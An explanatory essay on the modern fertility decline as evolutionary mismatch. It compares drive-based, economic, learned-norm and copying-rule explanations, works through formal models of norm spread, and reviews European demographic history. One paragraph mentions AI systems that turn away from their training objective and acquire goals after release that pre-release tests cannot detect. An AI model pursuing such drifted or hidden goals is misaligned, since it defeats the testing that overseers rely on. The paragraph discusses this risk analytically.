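# Cultural transmission and lifetime learning as sources of mismatch behaviour

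## The contraception example and the rival explanations of it

People in most of the world now have far fewer children than their ancestors did two hundred years ago. Demographers call this lasting fall the fertility decline. For Western countries, they often split it into two stages, which *Two universal pathways in demographic transition* (2026) describes. Births first fall to about two per woman, enough to replace the population, and later drop below that level as people marry less and start families later. Most people now live in countries with fewer than 2.1 births per woman, according to the 2026 review *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*.

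Biologists expect animals to breed more when they have more resources, but people did the opposite. In *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, Colleran (2016) points out that births fell as living standards rose, starting among wealthier families in technologically advanced countries. In 1986 the demographer Daniel Vining called this the "central theoretical problem of human sociobiology", the field that explains social behaviour by natural selection. Contraception became the standard example. An article in Discover magazine lists it first among habits that show people do not simply strive to spread their genes, followed by adopting unrelated children and taking vows of celibacy.

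Having few children could still leave more descendants in the long run, if richer and better schooled children had larger families themselves. The evidence so far is against this. Researchers who followed Swedish families for up to four generations found that small families raised the wealth and standing of descendants but reduced their number, as ProSocial World reports in *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants*. Lawson and Chen (2025) review several such studies from rich countries in *When parental care hurts* and conclude that people who have more children consistently end up with more long-term descendants. Nobody has yet found the delayed benefit, though four generations is a short time in evolution, and Colleran asks how many generations ought to count.

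### Fitness, mismatch and cultural transmission

Inclusive genetic fitness is the rate at which an individual's genes pass to later generations, through its own offspring and through the relatives it helps. An aunt who feeds her sister's children increases her own inclusive fitness. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, takes from the biologist Alan Grafen the point that fitness is a property of a design, and depends on the average number of offspring among animals with that design rather than on one individual's luck. A single childless couple therefore proves nothing about the puzzle, which concerns averages.

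Mismatch is behaviour that lowers reproductive success because the environment differs from the one in which the underlying trait evolved. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It* (Lloyd, Rao and colleagues, 2024), a researcher demonstrating a case has to identify the trait, the environment in which it evolved and the new environment in which it does harm. Water insects that lay their eggs on solar panels meet that standard. The insects find ponds by the polarised light that water reflects, and panels give off the same cue more strongly. In choice experiments by Horváth and colleagues, the insects preferred the panels to water and laid eggs on them. White borders around the panels made them 10 to 26 times less attractive, which is good evidence that the insects were responding to the polarised light.

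The human case is much less clear because researchers disagree about which trait is mismatched, although the environment has plainly changed and they can measure how many fewer descendants people leave. One candidate is an inherited drive, a motivation such as the desire for sex or status that develops in nearly everyone without teaching. Another is the readiness to adopt beliefs, norms and practices from other people through teaching, imitation and talk, a process called cultural transmission.

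Cultural transmission can be vertical, oblique or horizontal. In vertical transmission, people learn from their parents, as when a woman expects to have four children because her mother did. In oblique transmission, they learn from older people other than their parents, as when a pupil picks up from a teacher the idea that a career comes before marriage. In horizontal transmission, they learn from peers, as when a woman tries the pill because a friend described it. Vertical transmission is about as slow as genetic inheritance, whereas one teacher can reach a whole class. A habit of having few children can therefore spread obliquely and horizontally even though the people who practise it have few children to teach.

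People also choose whom to learn from. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people of high standing, and conformist bias is the tendency to copy what most people do. *Sex ratios and gender norms* (2024) cites several studies supporting each.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that people inherited desires for sex and status, which in the past led to children whether or not people wanted them. Contraception then let people satisfy these desires without having children. The anthropologist Paul Turke argued in 1989 that people have no strong motivation to conceive apart from the motivation to have sex, although once they have children, raising them well is among their strongest conscious goals.

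Pérusse (1993) tested part of this in *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, with a representative sample of men from an industrial society. The men's social status predicted how often they had sex, but not how many children they had. Pérusse used how often they had sex to estimate how many children they might have fathered without modern constraints, and status accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in that estimate. In *Can Evolutionary Psychology Explain Reproductive Behavior in the Contemporary United States?*, Kanazawa found a similar pattern in a large American sample. Wealthy men had more partners and more sex than poor men, but no more children.

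These results fit the drives explanation, since status is still linked to sex but sex is no longer linked to births. However, they don't explain why couples stop at two children, which is the most important step. Contraception would equally let them have six at convenient intervals, so a desire for sex alone does not explain the choice. Status may help explain it. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* proposes that people evolved to judge their rank within small groups, but now compare themselves with the most successful people in a city or on a screen. They feel behind, and keep investing in education and career past the point where it helps them find a partner or raise a family. The review's prediction is that people with wider comparison groups will want fewer children even when their resources are the same.

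Lawson and Chen set out a version of a different explanation, based on costs and benefits, that goes back to the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues. It holds that human parents evolved a capacity to adjust their care to its likely returns, at a time when children took few resources to raise, training added relatively little to their prospects and many died young. In modern societies, children cost a great deal, long schooling leads to better-paid work and almost every child survives, so parents put more into each child and have fewer. Parents need not weigh the returns consciously; behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour responds to local conditions, use "decision" for any process that adjusts behaviour to its payoffs.

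Raising a child has come to take more money and time. By 2015, an average middle-income American family spent about $233,610 to raise a child to the age of 17, 16% more than in the 1960s after inflation. Across eleven rich countries, mothers' daily time on direct childcare rose from 54 to 104 minutes between 1965 and 2012, while families were getting smaller. But parents choose much of this extra spending and time, and the anthropologist Ruth Mace has likened modern parenting to a runaway process in which families keep raising their spending to match one another. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016) also argue in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* that the trade-off between the number of children and the investment in each plays only a modest role in family size in settings close to those of human evolutionary history.

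A further difficulty with explaining small families by costs and benefits is that a calculation needs an aim. The Swedish parents who had small families gained descendants of higher standing. If they were calculating, they were not aiming for the most descendants. The aim of raising well-placed children could come from an inherited drive for status, or parents could have learned it.

According to the learned-norms explanation, people acquire new goals from others during life through this kind of learning. Colleran (2024), in *A Theory of Culture for Evolutionary Demography*, reviews evidence that people often have no clear reproductive goals, and that many form their ideal family size as they go along. She also compares western and eastern Germany. In the west, people may call a mother who returns to work a *Rabenmutter*, a "raven mother" who abandons her young, and 32% of women agreed that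 pre-school children suffer when mothers go back to work, compared with 13% in the formerly socialist east. Highly educated women in the west are more likely to remain childless than those in the east, where women tend to have children earlier and more readily expect to combine motherhood with a job.

These attitudes diverged within a few decades of separate government, far too fast for genetic change. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of norms. As recently as 2012, 27% of the most educated women in the west used day care, compared with more than 70% in the east, and this difference could reflect the supply of places as well as attitudes to using them.

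The last explanation is that natural selection built a tendency to copy successful people, because in small societies successful people mostly did things that also helped them to reproduce. In a modern economy, competition for top positions is stiff, and the people who win them have often put off or given up having children. Others copy this along with the rest of their behaviour. Schoolteachers are a good example of the people being copied, since they teach the value of education and also show it by their own example in class every day.

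Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006) propose another explanation in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*. Relatives have a genetic interest in one another's children and friends do not, so relatives may give advice that slightly more often favours having children. In a village full of kin, this small bias would maintain large-family norms. When people move to cities, schools and offices, they talk mostly with non-relatives, and the norms gradually change. Couples come to believe, for instance, that every child needs its own bedroom, and those with a three-bedroom house stop at two children.

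To test for this bias, Newson and colleagues gave 379 women, nearly 80% of them from Britain, one of sixteen stories in which a childless woman, Nicola, asks an older woman, Barbara, whether to have a baby. Barbara was Nicola's mother in some stories and her friend in others. The women wrote Barbara's reply and then gave their own opinion. Those who wrote as the mother were more inclined than those who wrote as the friend to favour whichever choice served Nicola's reproductive success, including waiting where that was better. The result supports the existence of the bias, but because the advice was imagined and came from internet volunteers, it is little guide to how strong the bias is in real families.

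Some evolutionary psychologists doubt that such influence could be so strong, because selection should have favoured people who resisted norms that led them to have fewer children. Newson and colleagues reply that human mothers depend on help from their group, and that groups that could agree on when to have children did better. As long as the group contained many relatives, following its norms was usually safe.

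### Innate or cultural?

On the copying-rules explanation, people inherit a rule for choosing whom to copy and use it to learn the small-family norm, so "innate" and "cultural" are not strict alternatives. A woman who has two children because the doctors and teachers she admires have two is acting on both the rule and the norm. The water insects are a fairly close parallel, because in both cases a rule that once led to good results now responds to a cue that no longer predicts them. In Lloyd and colleagues' terms, the copying rule is the mismatched trait, and schools, cities and mass media are the new environment.

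The choice between the cultural and drives explanations is only partly false, because the people around a woman matter much less on the drives explanation. On the cultural one, the same woman, with the same genes, would not have wanted two children if everyone she admired had eight.

This difference shows up in a first-meeting test, in which an agent is offered an option it has never come across and can learn nothing more before choosing. An agent that takes the option has a latent goal, a disposition that was already present. A learned goal exists only because of learning around or after the option's appearance. The drives explanation implies that people would take up contraception at first meeting. The learned-norms and copying-rules explanations imply that they would not, although the copying-rules explanation also implies that they are already disposed to acquire the goal once the right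 people display it. The costs-and-benefits explanation gives a mixed answer, because parents may already want well-placed children but still need to learn what schooling costs and what it earns. The test does not distinguish learning such facts from acquiring a goal.

Experimenters can easily run this test on insects by collecting them far from any glass and putting out a panel. They can hardly ever run it on people. Anyone old enough to use a contraceptive has had years of instruction from parents, neighbours and priests, and researchers may not raise children outside all culture to see what they would do. There is also no population whose birth rate is unaffected by culture to use as a comparison. Colleran notes that no human group reproduces at its biological maximum, because marriage rules, taboos on sex after a birth and other customs limit births everywhere.

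Contraception is rarely a new option, and it is rarely offered without other influences. Couples knew about withdrawal long before the pill, and the pill usually comes with a nurse who explains it and probably has views on family size. Accepting contraception also does not show that a woman wants a small family. In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, women use modern contraceptives to space their births, and users often have more children than non-users.

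AI researchers care about the difference because some of them cite contraception as a precedent for trained systems that turn away from what their training rewarded. A test before release could in principle expose a latent goal by giving the system the option to pursue it, but it could not detect a goal that the system learns only after release.

### What each explanation predicts

Researchers cannot run the direct test, so they have to compare the explanations by what each predicts. The most important predictions are about when births fall, where they fall, what happens when someone supplies contraceptives, and what happens when someone spreads a message about family size.

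| Explanation | Timing | Geography | Supplying contraceptives | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited drives | Births fall when effective contraceptives arrive, or when status competition sharpens | Follows supply, or exposure to cities and mass media | A large and early fall almost anywhere | Little effect beyond news that a method exists |
| Costs and benefits | Births fall after more children survive and schooling begins to pay | Follows wages, schools and child survival, whatever the local language or religion | A fall only among couples who already want fewer births | An effect if the message carries new and credible facts about costs or returns |
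| Learned norms | Births fall when the small-family idea arrives, even in a stagnant economy | Follows borders of language, religion and political history | Little effect where people still prize large families | An effect even without new facts, if people come to want something else |
| Copying rules | A slow start, then a rapid fall as kin networks thin out or admired people have few children | Follows contact between groups; closed groups change last | Little effect at first, more as users become visible | Depends on who sends it and how many others seem to agree |

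The slow start in the last row comes from conformist bias, which holds a new habit back while it is rare and speeds it up once enough people have adopted it. The timing predicted by prestige bias is less clear. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* notes, in connection with a study of Chilean women, that cultural models generally assume the decline begins with influential, high-status people and spreads to others through networks, media and institutions. But where there are few schools and no jobs off the farm, having fewer children doesn't make anyone more successful. Alvergne, Gurmu and colleagues (2011), in *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia*, suggest that prestige bias would slow the early spread of small families in such places. A late start is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people copy those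 with prestige.

If a small-family norm spreads through contact, it should reach poorer neighbours before their own economy would lead them to it, particularly if they share a language or religion. Isolated communities should lag behind. The Old Order Anabaptists in the United States fit this prediction. They often have large families despite living in a rich country, which is hard to explain by the surrounding economy or the supply of contraceptives alone.

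Many observations fit every explanation. Educated women have fewer children nearly everywhere, for example, but education raises the income a mother gives up, puts her on a longer status ladder, and exposes her to teachers and classmates with other ideas. Colleran raises the same problem with imitation, since a couple who copy their prosperous neighbours' small family may be following prestige or treating the neighbours as evidence of what small families achieve. One partial remedy is to ask whether a woman's own schooling and income predict her births better than the behaviour of the people around her does, a comparison that Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014) make in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*.

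More than one of these explanations can be true at once. The economist Robin Hanson, in *How Weak Is Cultural Evolution?*, lists nine ways once useful habits may now misfire, among them contraception, the pursuit of status, pensions that replace children as security in old age, and the loss of kin living close by. If all of these changed during the same fertility decline, we could learn little from it about the effect of any one. Cases are more useful when contraceptives become available and little else changes, or when a new message reaches people whose wages, schools and clinics stay the same.

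## Mathematical models of how a small-family norm can spread

A norm that leads people to have fewer children is at a disadvantage, because the people who hold it have fewer children to pass it on to. Since the 1970s, researchers have built mathematical models to work out how much copying it would take for such a norm to spread despite natural selection, and what other conditions it would need. These models cannot show that culture caused the fertility decline.

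Colleran divides the problem into the origin of low fertility (why anyone first chose a small family), its spread (how others came to do the same) and its maintenance (whether small families can last once they are normal). Different processes may drive each stage, and most of the models deal with spread.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and is simpler than any published model. Suppose every adult follows either a small-family norm or a large-family norm. Small-family adults raise w_L children each, large-family adults raise w_H, and children start out with their parents' norm. When they grow up, those with the large-family norm each meet k other people, and each person they meet who follows the small-family norm gives them a probability a of copying it.

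While the small-family norm is rare, nearly everyone else follows the other one. Each small-family adult therefore meets about k large-family adults and converts ka of them on average, so that one follower becomes 1 + ka. Followers also have fewer children. Taking both into account, the norm's share of the population multiplies each generation by (w_L/w_H)(1 + ka), and the norm grows if

(w_L/w_H)(1 + ka) > 1.

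Suppose small-family parents raise half as many children as large-family parents, and that a is 0.15. With ten contacts, the factor is 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25, so the norm's share grows by a quarter each generation. With two contacts, it is 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65, and the norm dies out. The threshold for the norm to spread is between six and seven contacts. People with the same genes and the same readiness to copy would therefore adopt small families in a town, where they have many contacts, but not on an isolated farm.

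However, growth of a quarter per generation is slow. The norm would take about ten generations, or some 250 years, to spread from 0.1% to 1% of the population. People would need twenty contacts for the norm to double each generation.

The example also assumes that large-family adults copy small-family adults but never the reverse. If both groups copied each other equally readily, gains and losses would cancel, and the norm's share would halve every generation however many people each adult met. The parameter a therefore measures how much more readily people switch to small families than away from them. Extra contact helps the norm only if people already favour copying it, and a good model has to explain why they would.

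### Status and schooling

One reason a small-family norm can spread is that people with few children may have more influence. *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model* (Boyd and Richerson, 1976) treats genes and culture as two sets of instructions that both shape behaviour but pass between people by different rules. Parents pass on genes once, at conception, while people pass on culture over many years, often to people they aren't related to. Someone who puts less effort into having children and more into teaching may therefore pass their genes to fewer people but their culture to more. Boyd and Richerson suggest celibate priesthoods as a possible example.

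The result has been compared to a game between two players. Selection on genes favours whatever behaviour leaves the most children given the current culture, while selection on culture favours whatever behaviour the most people imitate given the current genes. Behaviour settles where neither process can change it further, and people there usually have fewer children than they could. Two chromosomes in the same body have no such conflict, because parents pass both on in the same way.

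Boyd and Richerson's model partly answers the objection that selection should have favoured people who resisted harmful norms. In the model, the ability to learn from others has to increase the number of children people have, but only on average across everything they learn. Particular habits can substantially reduce that number, as long as learning also makes possible useful behaviour that genes alone could not produce.

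Richerson and Boyd applied the idea to modern careers in a 1984 model, which Colleran describes. People who win top positions have often put off having children. If they are even slightly more visible than ordinary parents, others will copy their choices more often. Small families can become more common without anyone recommending them, because people may copy only the long education or the devotion to work and have fewer children as a result.

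Richerson and Boyd, in a passage quoted in the blog post *Hail Richerson & Boyd*, use the same reasoning to explain the large families of Anabaptists such as the Amish and Hutterites, whose customs, they argue, block the kind of cultural influence that affects everyone else. In the worked example, such a community would have a low k, and also a low a if its members do not admire successful outsiders.

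This is one of the few cultural models that address the origin of small families as well as their spread. But it depends on people wanting high positions badly enough to delay having children, and that desire could come from an inherited drive for status. In that case, the drive would start the shift to small families and copying would spread it.

Schools could also increase the influence of people with few children. *Cultural niche construction and the evolution of small family size* (Ihara and Feldman, 2004) models a population in which parents pass on a preference for more or less education. The more educated the population, the more its young people learn from teachers and other elders instead of their parents. Ihara and Feldman also assume that people with fewer children are more likely to reach influential positions such as teaching. Small families can then spread even if people with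 few children are only slightly over-represented in these positions, provided that education greatly increases learning from non-parents. "Niche construction" here means that one cultural trait, education, changes the conditions in which another, small family size, spreads.

Kendal and colleagues circulated a model of learning from peers in 2005, and Denton, Kendal and colleagues (2023) published it as *Cultural niche construction with application to fertility control*. In this model, people either accept or reject the idea of contraception. Couples who both accept it have a fraction f fewer children than couples who both reject it, and mixed couples lose half as much. Children learn first from their parents and then from their peers, at a rate h. The symbol ψ stands for the strength of conformist bias, which starts to help the idea once more than half of people accept it. If parents pass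 on acceptance and rejection equally well, the idea can spread from a rare start when

(1 − f/2)(1 + h(1 − ψ)) > 1.

This has the same form as the condition in the worked example, with the reduction in children in the first bracket and the gain from copying in the second. The reduction is only f/2 because a person who accepts a rare idea will nearly always have a partner who does not. If h is 0.2, the idea can spread only if f is below a third when there is no conformity (ψ = 0), or below about 18% when ψ is 0.5. Under full conformity (ψ = 1), the idea can never begin to spread.

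Education helps the idea spread by increasing copying among peers. In one of Denton and colleagues' cases, couples who accept contraception have 60% fewer children, and h is again 0.2. The idea disappears if universal education raises copying by only a fifth, but everyone eventually accepts it if education triples copying. The spread depends on the population's average education, so the model implies that women with little schooling will also have fewer children if they live among educated people.

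For some parameter values, the model has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone or nobody accepts contraception, and the initial share of accepters determines which one is reached. Two regions with identical schools could therefore end up with different family sizes because of their earlier history. Ihara and Feldman's model, by contrast, always leads to a single outcome.

The speed of change in these models is less realistic. Denton and colleagues show runs of 500 generations, more than ten thousand years, starting with about two accepters in every 100,000 people. They chose these values to illustrate the possible outcomes, not to reconstruct an actual fertility decline. With a larger initial group, the norm would spread in less time.

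Borenstein, Kendal and Feldman extended the model to a network of populations in contact. According to Colleran, they found that less educated groups began having small families at a lower level of education than they would have in isolation. This fits the pattern reported by the demographers Bongaarts and Watkins in 1996, that births first fell in highly developed countries and later declines began at lower levels of development. Cheaper and better contraceptives could also have contributed to this pattern.

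### The loss of relatives

Newson and colleagues attribute the bias towards small families to the loss of relatives' advice. In their model, each adolescent learns from one parent and one non-parent, and A is the weight of the parent's influence on the adolescent's beliefs. Parents with the small-family norm sometimes teach the large-family norm, and non-parents with the large-family norm sometimes teach the small-family norm.

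If these two biases are equally strong and everyone has the same number of children, the share of people with the large-family norm settles at A. That share would be 90% in a village where parents have 90% of the influence, and 20% in a city where they have 20%. However weak the biases are, the share settles at the same level, only more slowly.

But people with the large-family norm have more children, and how many more strongly affects how far the small-family norm spreads. Suppose both biases are 10% and parents have 20% of the influence. If large-family adults have 10% more children than small-family adults, Newson and colleagues' equations give a population in which about 43% hold the large-family norm. If they have twice as many children, about 92% do. A weak bias can therefore reduce family size in small steps, with each new norm only slightly below the last, but it can't take a population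 from eight children to four in one step. Newson and colleagues describe a gradual erosion of norms, which is the easier case.

The model depends on a bias in what people tell others, but their experiment with Nicola and Barbara supports this premise only in part. Whether Barbara was Nicola's mother or her friend made no significant difference overall to the replies that the women wrote on Barbara's behalf. A difference appeared only when the women gave their own opinion afterwards.

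Even then, the clearest effect was to discourage pregnancy. When Nicola's husband was dying, women who had written as the mother had about 0.3 times the odds of favouring a baby compared with women who had written as the friend. When her situation was easier, those who had written as the mother were about twice as likely to favour a baby, but this difference was not statistically significant. The experiment also did not test whether friends actively steer people towards small families, as non-parents do in the model. Colleran adds that studies of how relatives affect fertility have found very mixed results.

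### Why births fell after deaths

Death rates usually fell before birth rates. Models by Ihara and Feldman and by Denton and colleagues reproduce this order by assuming that education improves survival. As education spreads, deaths fall first, and births fall only when education is common enough for the small-family norm to start spreading. If the norm can spread without education, births and deaths start to fall together.

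In *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits* (2020), Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues asked whether lower death rates could themselves help small families to spread. Their basic model has fast and slow reproducers who die at the same rate and compete for limited room. They assume that slow reproducers have more influence, so more people switch from fast to slow reproduction than the other way.

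When death rates are high, deaths keep making room, and fast reproducers fill it before copying has much effect. When death rates are low, there is little room, so the fast reproducers' advantage builds up more slowly, while people go on copying as before. Slow reproducers take over completely once the death rate falls below

r_s / (1 + (r_f − r_s)/β),

where r_f and r_s are the birth rates of fast and slow reproducers when there is plenty of room, and β is the net rate of switching to slow reproduction. For illustration, suppose that these birth rates are 8 and 4 per 100 people per year, and that β is 0.02 per year. Slow reproducers would take over if fewer than about 1.3% of people died each year, and fast reproducers would if more than about 2.7% did. In between, the two would coexist.

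Wodarz and colleagues also simulated a growing population spread over many settlements. After they lowered the death rate, the average reproduction rate halved within about two to three generations, or 50 to 100 years. This decline is far faster than the one in Denton and colleagues' runs and close to the speed of real declines. However, Wodarz and colleagues chose the parameters to produce this speed, so the simulation shows only that copying could have acted fast enough.

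The result depends on crowding. If a population can grow exponentially without limit, the death rate doesn't affect which norm wins. In one version of the model, children survive only if there is an empty space next to their parent, which Wodarz and colleagues compare to infant mortality rising with crowding. But during the actual decline in births, more children were surviving. Wodarz and colleagues cite evidence that human fertility and preferred family size vary with population density, even in the periods when births were falling. However, the costs-and-benefits explanation also predicts that births fall after deaths do, so the order of events does little to decide between that explanation and the model.

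Another possibility is that a single trait both lowers fertility and improves survival. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* describes a 2013 model by Fogarty and colleagues in which such a trait could spread to everyone under some modes of transmission while the population grew. The model included age, so people could learn from parents when young and from others later. According to Colleran, the model also implies that norms will not lower births where people have little chance to learn from their peers.

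### Whether low fertility can last

In a further version of their model, Wodarz and colleagues allowed family size to vary continuously. People adopt a weighted average of their own and their neighbours' reproduction rates, giving slightly less weight to neighbours who reproduce faster than they do. They also make occasional copying errors of 2%, equally likely to raise or lower the rate. At high death rates, reproduction rises to its maximum. At intermediate death rates it settles at a moderate level, and at low death rates it keeps falling until the population dies out.

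Fertility declines in this model because many people copy a slightly biased average, generation after generation, even though nobody aims for a very small family. Wodarz and colleagues connect this decline with the low fertility of Western Europe, and with surveys in German-speaking countries in which the average ideal family size was about 1.7 children. The decline leads to extinction only if the bias stays the same however few children people have.

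In *Correlations in fertility across generations*, Kolk, Cownden and Enquist model what happens when some people are less open to small families than others. They distinguish between the preferences people get from their parents and the lifestyles they adopt, partly by copying others. Colleran describes two versions of the model and says that 80% of people start with a preference for low fertility.

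In the first version, children reliably take on their parents' preferences. Small families spread at first among people who are open to them. But people who are not open to them have more children, most of whom share their parents' preference, and large families eventually prevail. In the second version, several preferences affect family size, and children's preferences can differ from their parents'. Small families can then last only if new lifestyles that favour them keep appearing at a high rate.

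The preferences in this model are latent goals, since people have them before they encounter the lifestyle. A theory in which small families spread by copying can therefore still depend on an existing disposition. The model works in much the same way whether parents pass on the preference by teaching or through their genes, so we can't use it to determine which occurred. Genetic studies of fertility are better evidence on that.

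Researchers can measure how closely children resemble their parents. Kolk and colleagues report that the link between parents' and children's fertility is substantial and has grown over time. *Aggregating the Fertility Transition*, a study of 40 developing countries in the second half of the twentieth century, found evidence that mothers and daughters first became less alike in family size and later more alike. In theory, this change helps births fall at first and then limits how far they fall.

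A stronger link would favour a return to large families, but only if it is strong enough. For example, a group that raises four children per couple shrinks if fewer than half of those children keep the group's norm and nobody joins from outside.

### The missing starting point

Colleran's main criticism is that the cultural models typically depend on high-status people already having fewer children. This is reasonable in a model of how small families spread, but it doesn't explain why high-status people had small families in the first place. Wodarz and colleagues note that before fertility declined, wealthier people tended to have more children. Copying the rich would then have spread large families. Something had to change the behaviour of the rich first, possibly the cost of children, the rewards of a career or a new idea. Richerson and Boyd's model of competition for positions is one proposed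 explanation.

The models also simplify how people act on what they learn. Colleran objects that the models usually give everyone equal access to information and complete freedom to have the family they want, and rarely include differences in wealth. Some models equate using contraception with wanting few children. In Denton and colleagues' model, peers can persuade someone to accept contraception but not to reject it. Real users often stop, the subject of *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*. If they stop mostly because others persuade them to, the net rate of copying would be lower than in the model, and the norm would spread more slowly or not at all.

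In early models by researchers who favour the costs-and-benefits explanation, raising the cost of marriage and of bringing up children is enough to make very small families the best choice, even if people don't copy one another. But these models define the best choice as the one that leaves the most descendants, and real small families don't do that. According to Colleran, researchers who modelled competition between family lines found it extremely difficult to create conditions in which late-breeding lines with few children outlasted early-breeding lines with many.

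The inherited-drives explanation has hardly any formal models to compare with these. Many evolutionary psychologists accept it, but Colleran found "almost no theoretical work on fertility decline from this perspective" and left it out of the rest of her review. The lack of models is not evidence against the explanation, and the basic idea may have seemed too simple to need one. Anyone who built a model would have to specify how fast births should fall as contraceptives become available, and why couples who want sex and status stop at two children rather than none.

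## The historical record of falling birth rates

American women who reached childbearing age around 1800 had seven to eight births on average, according to Bailey and Hershbein (2015), and by 1930 the average was between two and three. Most of the early fall therefore came before effective contraceptives such as the pill, which went on sale in 1960. This timing conflicts with the simplest version of the inherited-drives explanation, which implies that births fell when couples got effective contraceptives.

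### Was the option new?

Couples relied mostly on withdrawal and abstinence to limit births during Europe's fertility decline. Spolaore and Wacziarg point out in *Fertility and Modernity* (2022) that people had known about withdrawal since biblical times. Condoms made of sheep gut or fish bladder existed by about 1700, but they were too expensive for general use, and men used them mainly in brothels.

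Before the decline, western Europeans limited births chiefly by marrying late or not at all, which many people began to do after the Black Death. Partly for this reason, Swedish women had only about 4.5 children each before the decline, whereas most populations outside Europe started their declines from six or more, as Vogl (2026) reports in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*. Late marriage reduces births regardless of how many children a couple already has, but the newer behaviour was to stop after having a few. Swedish births between 1900 and 1950 fit this pattern, as birth rates fell by more than 77% among women in their forties and by more than 45% among women in their thirties, while teenage births rose.

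Ireland's birth rate stayed low after the famine of the 1840s, largely because so many people married late or never. But births within marriage were among the last in Europe to fall, and in County Dublin the decline began only in 1943.

Married couples had other old ways to limit family size. Long breastfeeding and taboos on sex after a birth spaced children out. Women in many places took herbs to prevent or end a pregnancy, although surviving recipes are poor evidence of how well the herbs worked or how many women used them. Infanticide, which Kaj Sotala has brought into the debate about AI, needed no technology. In parts of eastern Japan in the eighteenth century, many couples raised only two or three children and killed other newborns.

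People could have sex and raise few children long before modern contraception, and some did, so its arrival cannot explain the first century of the decline. The pill may help to explain why births fell further after 1960, but not the earlier and larger fall. Someone who favours the drives explanation could argue that withdrawal takes self-control and spoils some of the pleasure, and that the pill was the first method to separate sex from births without much of either drawback.

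### Coale's preconditions and the Princeton project

In 1973 the demographer Ansley Coale listed three conditions that must hold before births within marriage fall. Couples must regard family size as something they can decide, which Coale described as being within the "calculus of conscious choice". They must also see some advantage in having fewer children and have an effective way to limit births. Demographers often shorten the list to "ready, willing and able".

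Vogl writes that economists have typically taken the first condition for granted and assumed that the third usually holds, so they have concentrated on the second. If withdrawal was available to nearly everyone, they were largely right about the third. The first is more doubtful, because a couple who believe that God decides how many children they have may never have thought of a number they would prefer. More expensive schooling or a better contraceptive might make little difference to them, since they have no preferred number to change.

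Coale also led the Princeton European Fertility Project, which in the 1960s and 1970s collected birth records from hundreds of European regions. To separate control within marriage from late marriage, its researchers used an index of marital fertility:

I_g = B / Σ M_j G_j.

B is the number of births to married women, M_j is the number of married women in age group j, and G_j is the birth rate of Hutterite women of that age. The Hutterites did not limit births, so the index compares actual births with a number close to the maximum. For example, if a region's married women would have had 400 births a year at Hutterite rates and actually had 280, its index is 0.70. The project dated the start of each region's decline to the first 10% fall in its index, which in this example is a fall to 0.63.

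The project found that, across regions, the decline in births was only weakly related to industrialisation and child mortality. This surprised people who had expected births to fall as countries grew richer and fewer children died. Birth rates fell in France before they fell in England, although England industrialised first. In neighbouring regions that shared a language or a history, birth rates tended to fall at around the same time, even when their economies differed.

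In Belgium, the best-known case, the demographer Ron Lesthaeghe matched 70 French-speaking villages with nearby Dutch-speaking villages in similar economic circumstances. Births fell first in the French-speaking village in 62 of the 70 pairs, and on average about 20 years earlier. People seldom married across the language border, and they did not adopt each other's attitudes to family size.

Spolaore and Wacziarg also compare cities. In 1880, 59% of people in French-speaking Liège and 61% in Dutch-speaking Bruges could read, but birth rates began to fall in 1875 in Liège and in 1905 in Bruges. Barcelona and Bilbao also had similar literacy, but their declines began 60 years apart. These pairs are weaker evidence than the villages. Liège was a centre of coal and iron and Bruges was not, so parents in the two cities could have faced different costs even if they were equally likely to read.

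The timing of the decline followed religious boundaries less closely than linguistic ones. Some of the last regions where birth rates fell were in Catholic Ireland and Spain, but they fell early in France and French-speaking Belgium, which were also Catholic. How much authority the Church still had over people may have mattered more than their denomination.

Critics of the project, including the economic historian Timothy Guinnane, objected that its methods could miss the beginning of a decline because each region's index is an average. If a tenth of couples halve the number of children they have, the index falls by only 5%, which is below the 10% threshold, so the region counts as unchanged. If the first couples to limit births were, say, educated townspeople with good economic reasons, researchers who looked only at regional averages would miss both the early start and the reasons for it.

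Critics also doubted that couples always limited births by stopping at a target number, since longer breastfeeding would lower the index too. Brown and Guinnane (2007) challenged the project's statistical methods. These objections weaken the project's case against economic causes more than its evidence about language, because coarse data easily produce weak correlations but do not easily produce sharp differences between neighbouring villages.

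### France and the spread of small families

French births began to fall before the Revolution of 1789. In 1778 the writer Jean-Baptiste Moheau complained that the French were having fewer children out of selfishness and that they no longer felt a religious or civic duty to reproduce. Blanc (2023), in *The Cultural Origins of the Demographic Transition in France*, attributes the early decline to secularisation.

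One of Blanc's measures comes from 1791, when the revolutionary state demanded authority over the Church and many priests refused. Places where more priests refused, presumably because religion was stronger there, had higher fertility a generation later. Fertility was lower where more people had subscribed to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, even after Blanc allowed for industry, towns and literacy. But fertility had started to fall before 1791, so the priests' choices cannot show whether religion weakened before families shrank.

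Another explanation for the decline is economic. After the French Revolution, the state made many places change their inheritance customs, and parents who had to divide a farm among all their children had a reason to have fewer. Vogl cites a 2026 study by Gay and colleagues in which the initial declines in fertility were concentrated in the municipalities that had to change their customs. These reforms could have sped up the decline, but they came too late to start it.

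Spolaore and Wacziarg investigated whether the behaviour spread from France to the rest of Europe. Using the Princeton data for 775 regions in 25 countries, they matched each region to the language or dialect its people traditionally spoke. They then measured each language's distance from Parisian French on the family tree of languages, on a scale from 0 to 10. Italian, for instance, is six steps away.

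Within the same country, birth rates began to fall about 2.2 years later for each additional step between a region's language and French, after they allowed for geography. The figure rose to 3.9 years when they also allowed for literacy, towns, population density and distance to coal, though they had data for only 296 regions. Distance from English, the language of the first industrial country, had a smaller effect that disappeared once they included these economic measures. They repeated the comparison with the languages of 22 other capitals, and distance from French still predicted the date of the decline in every case.

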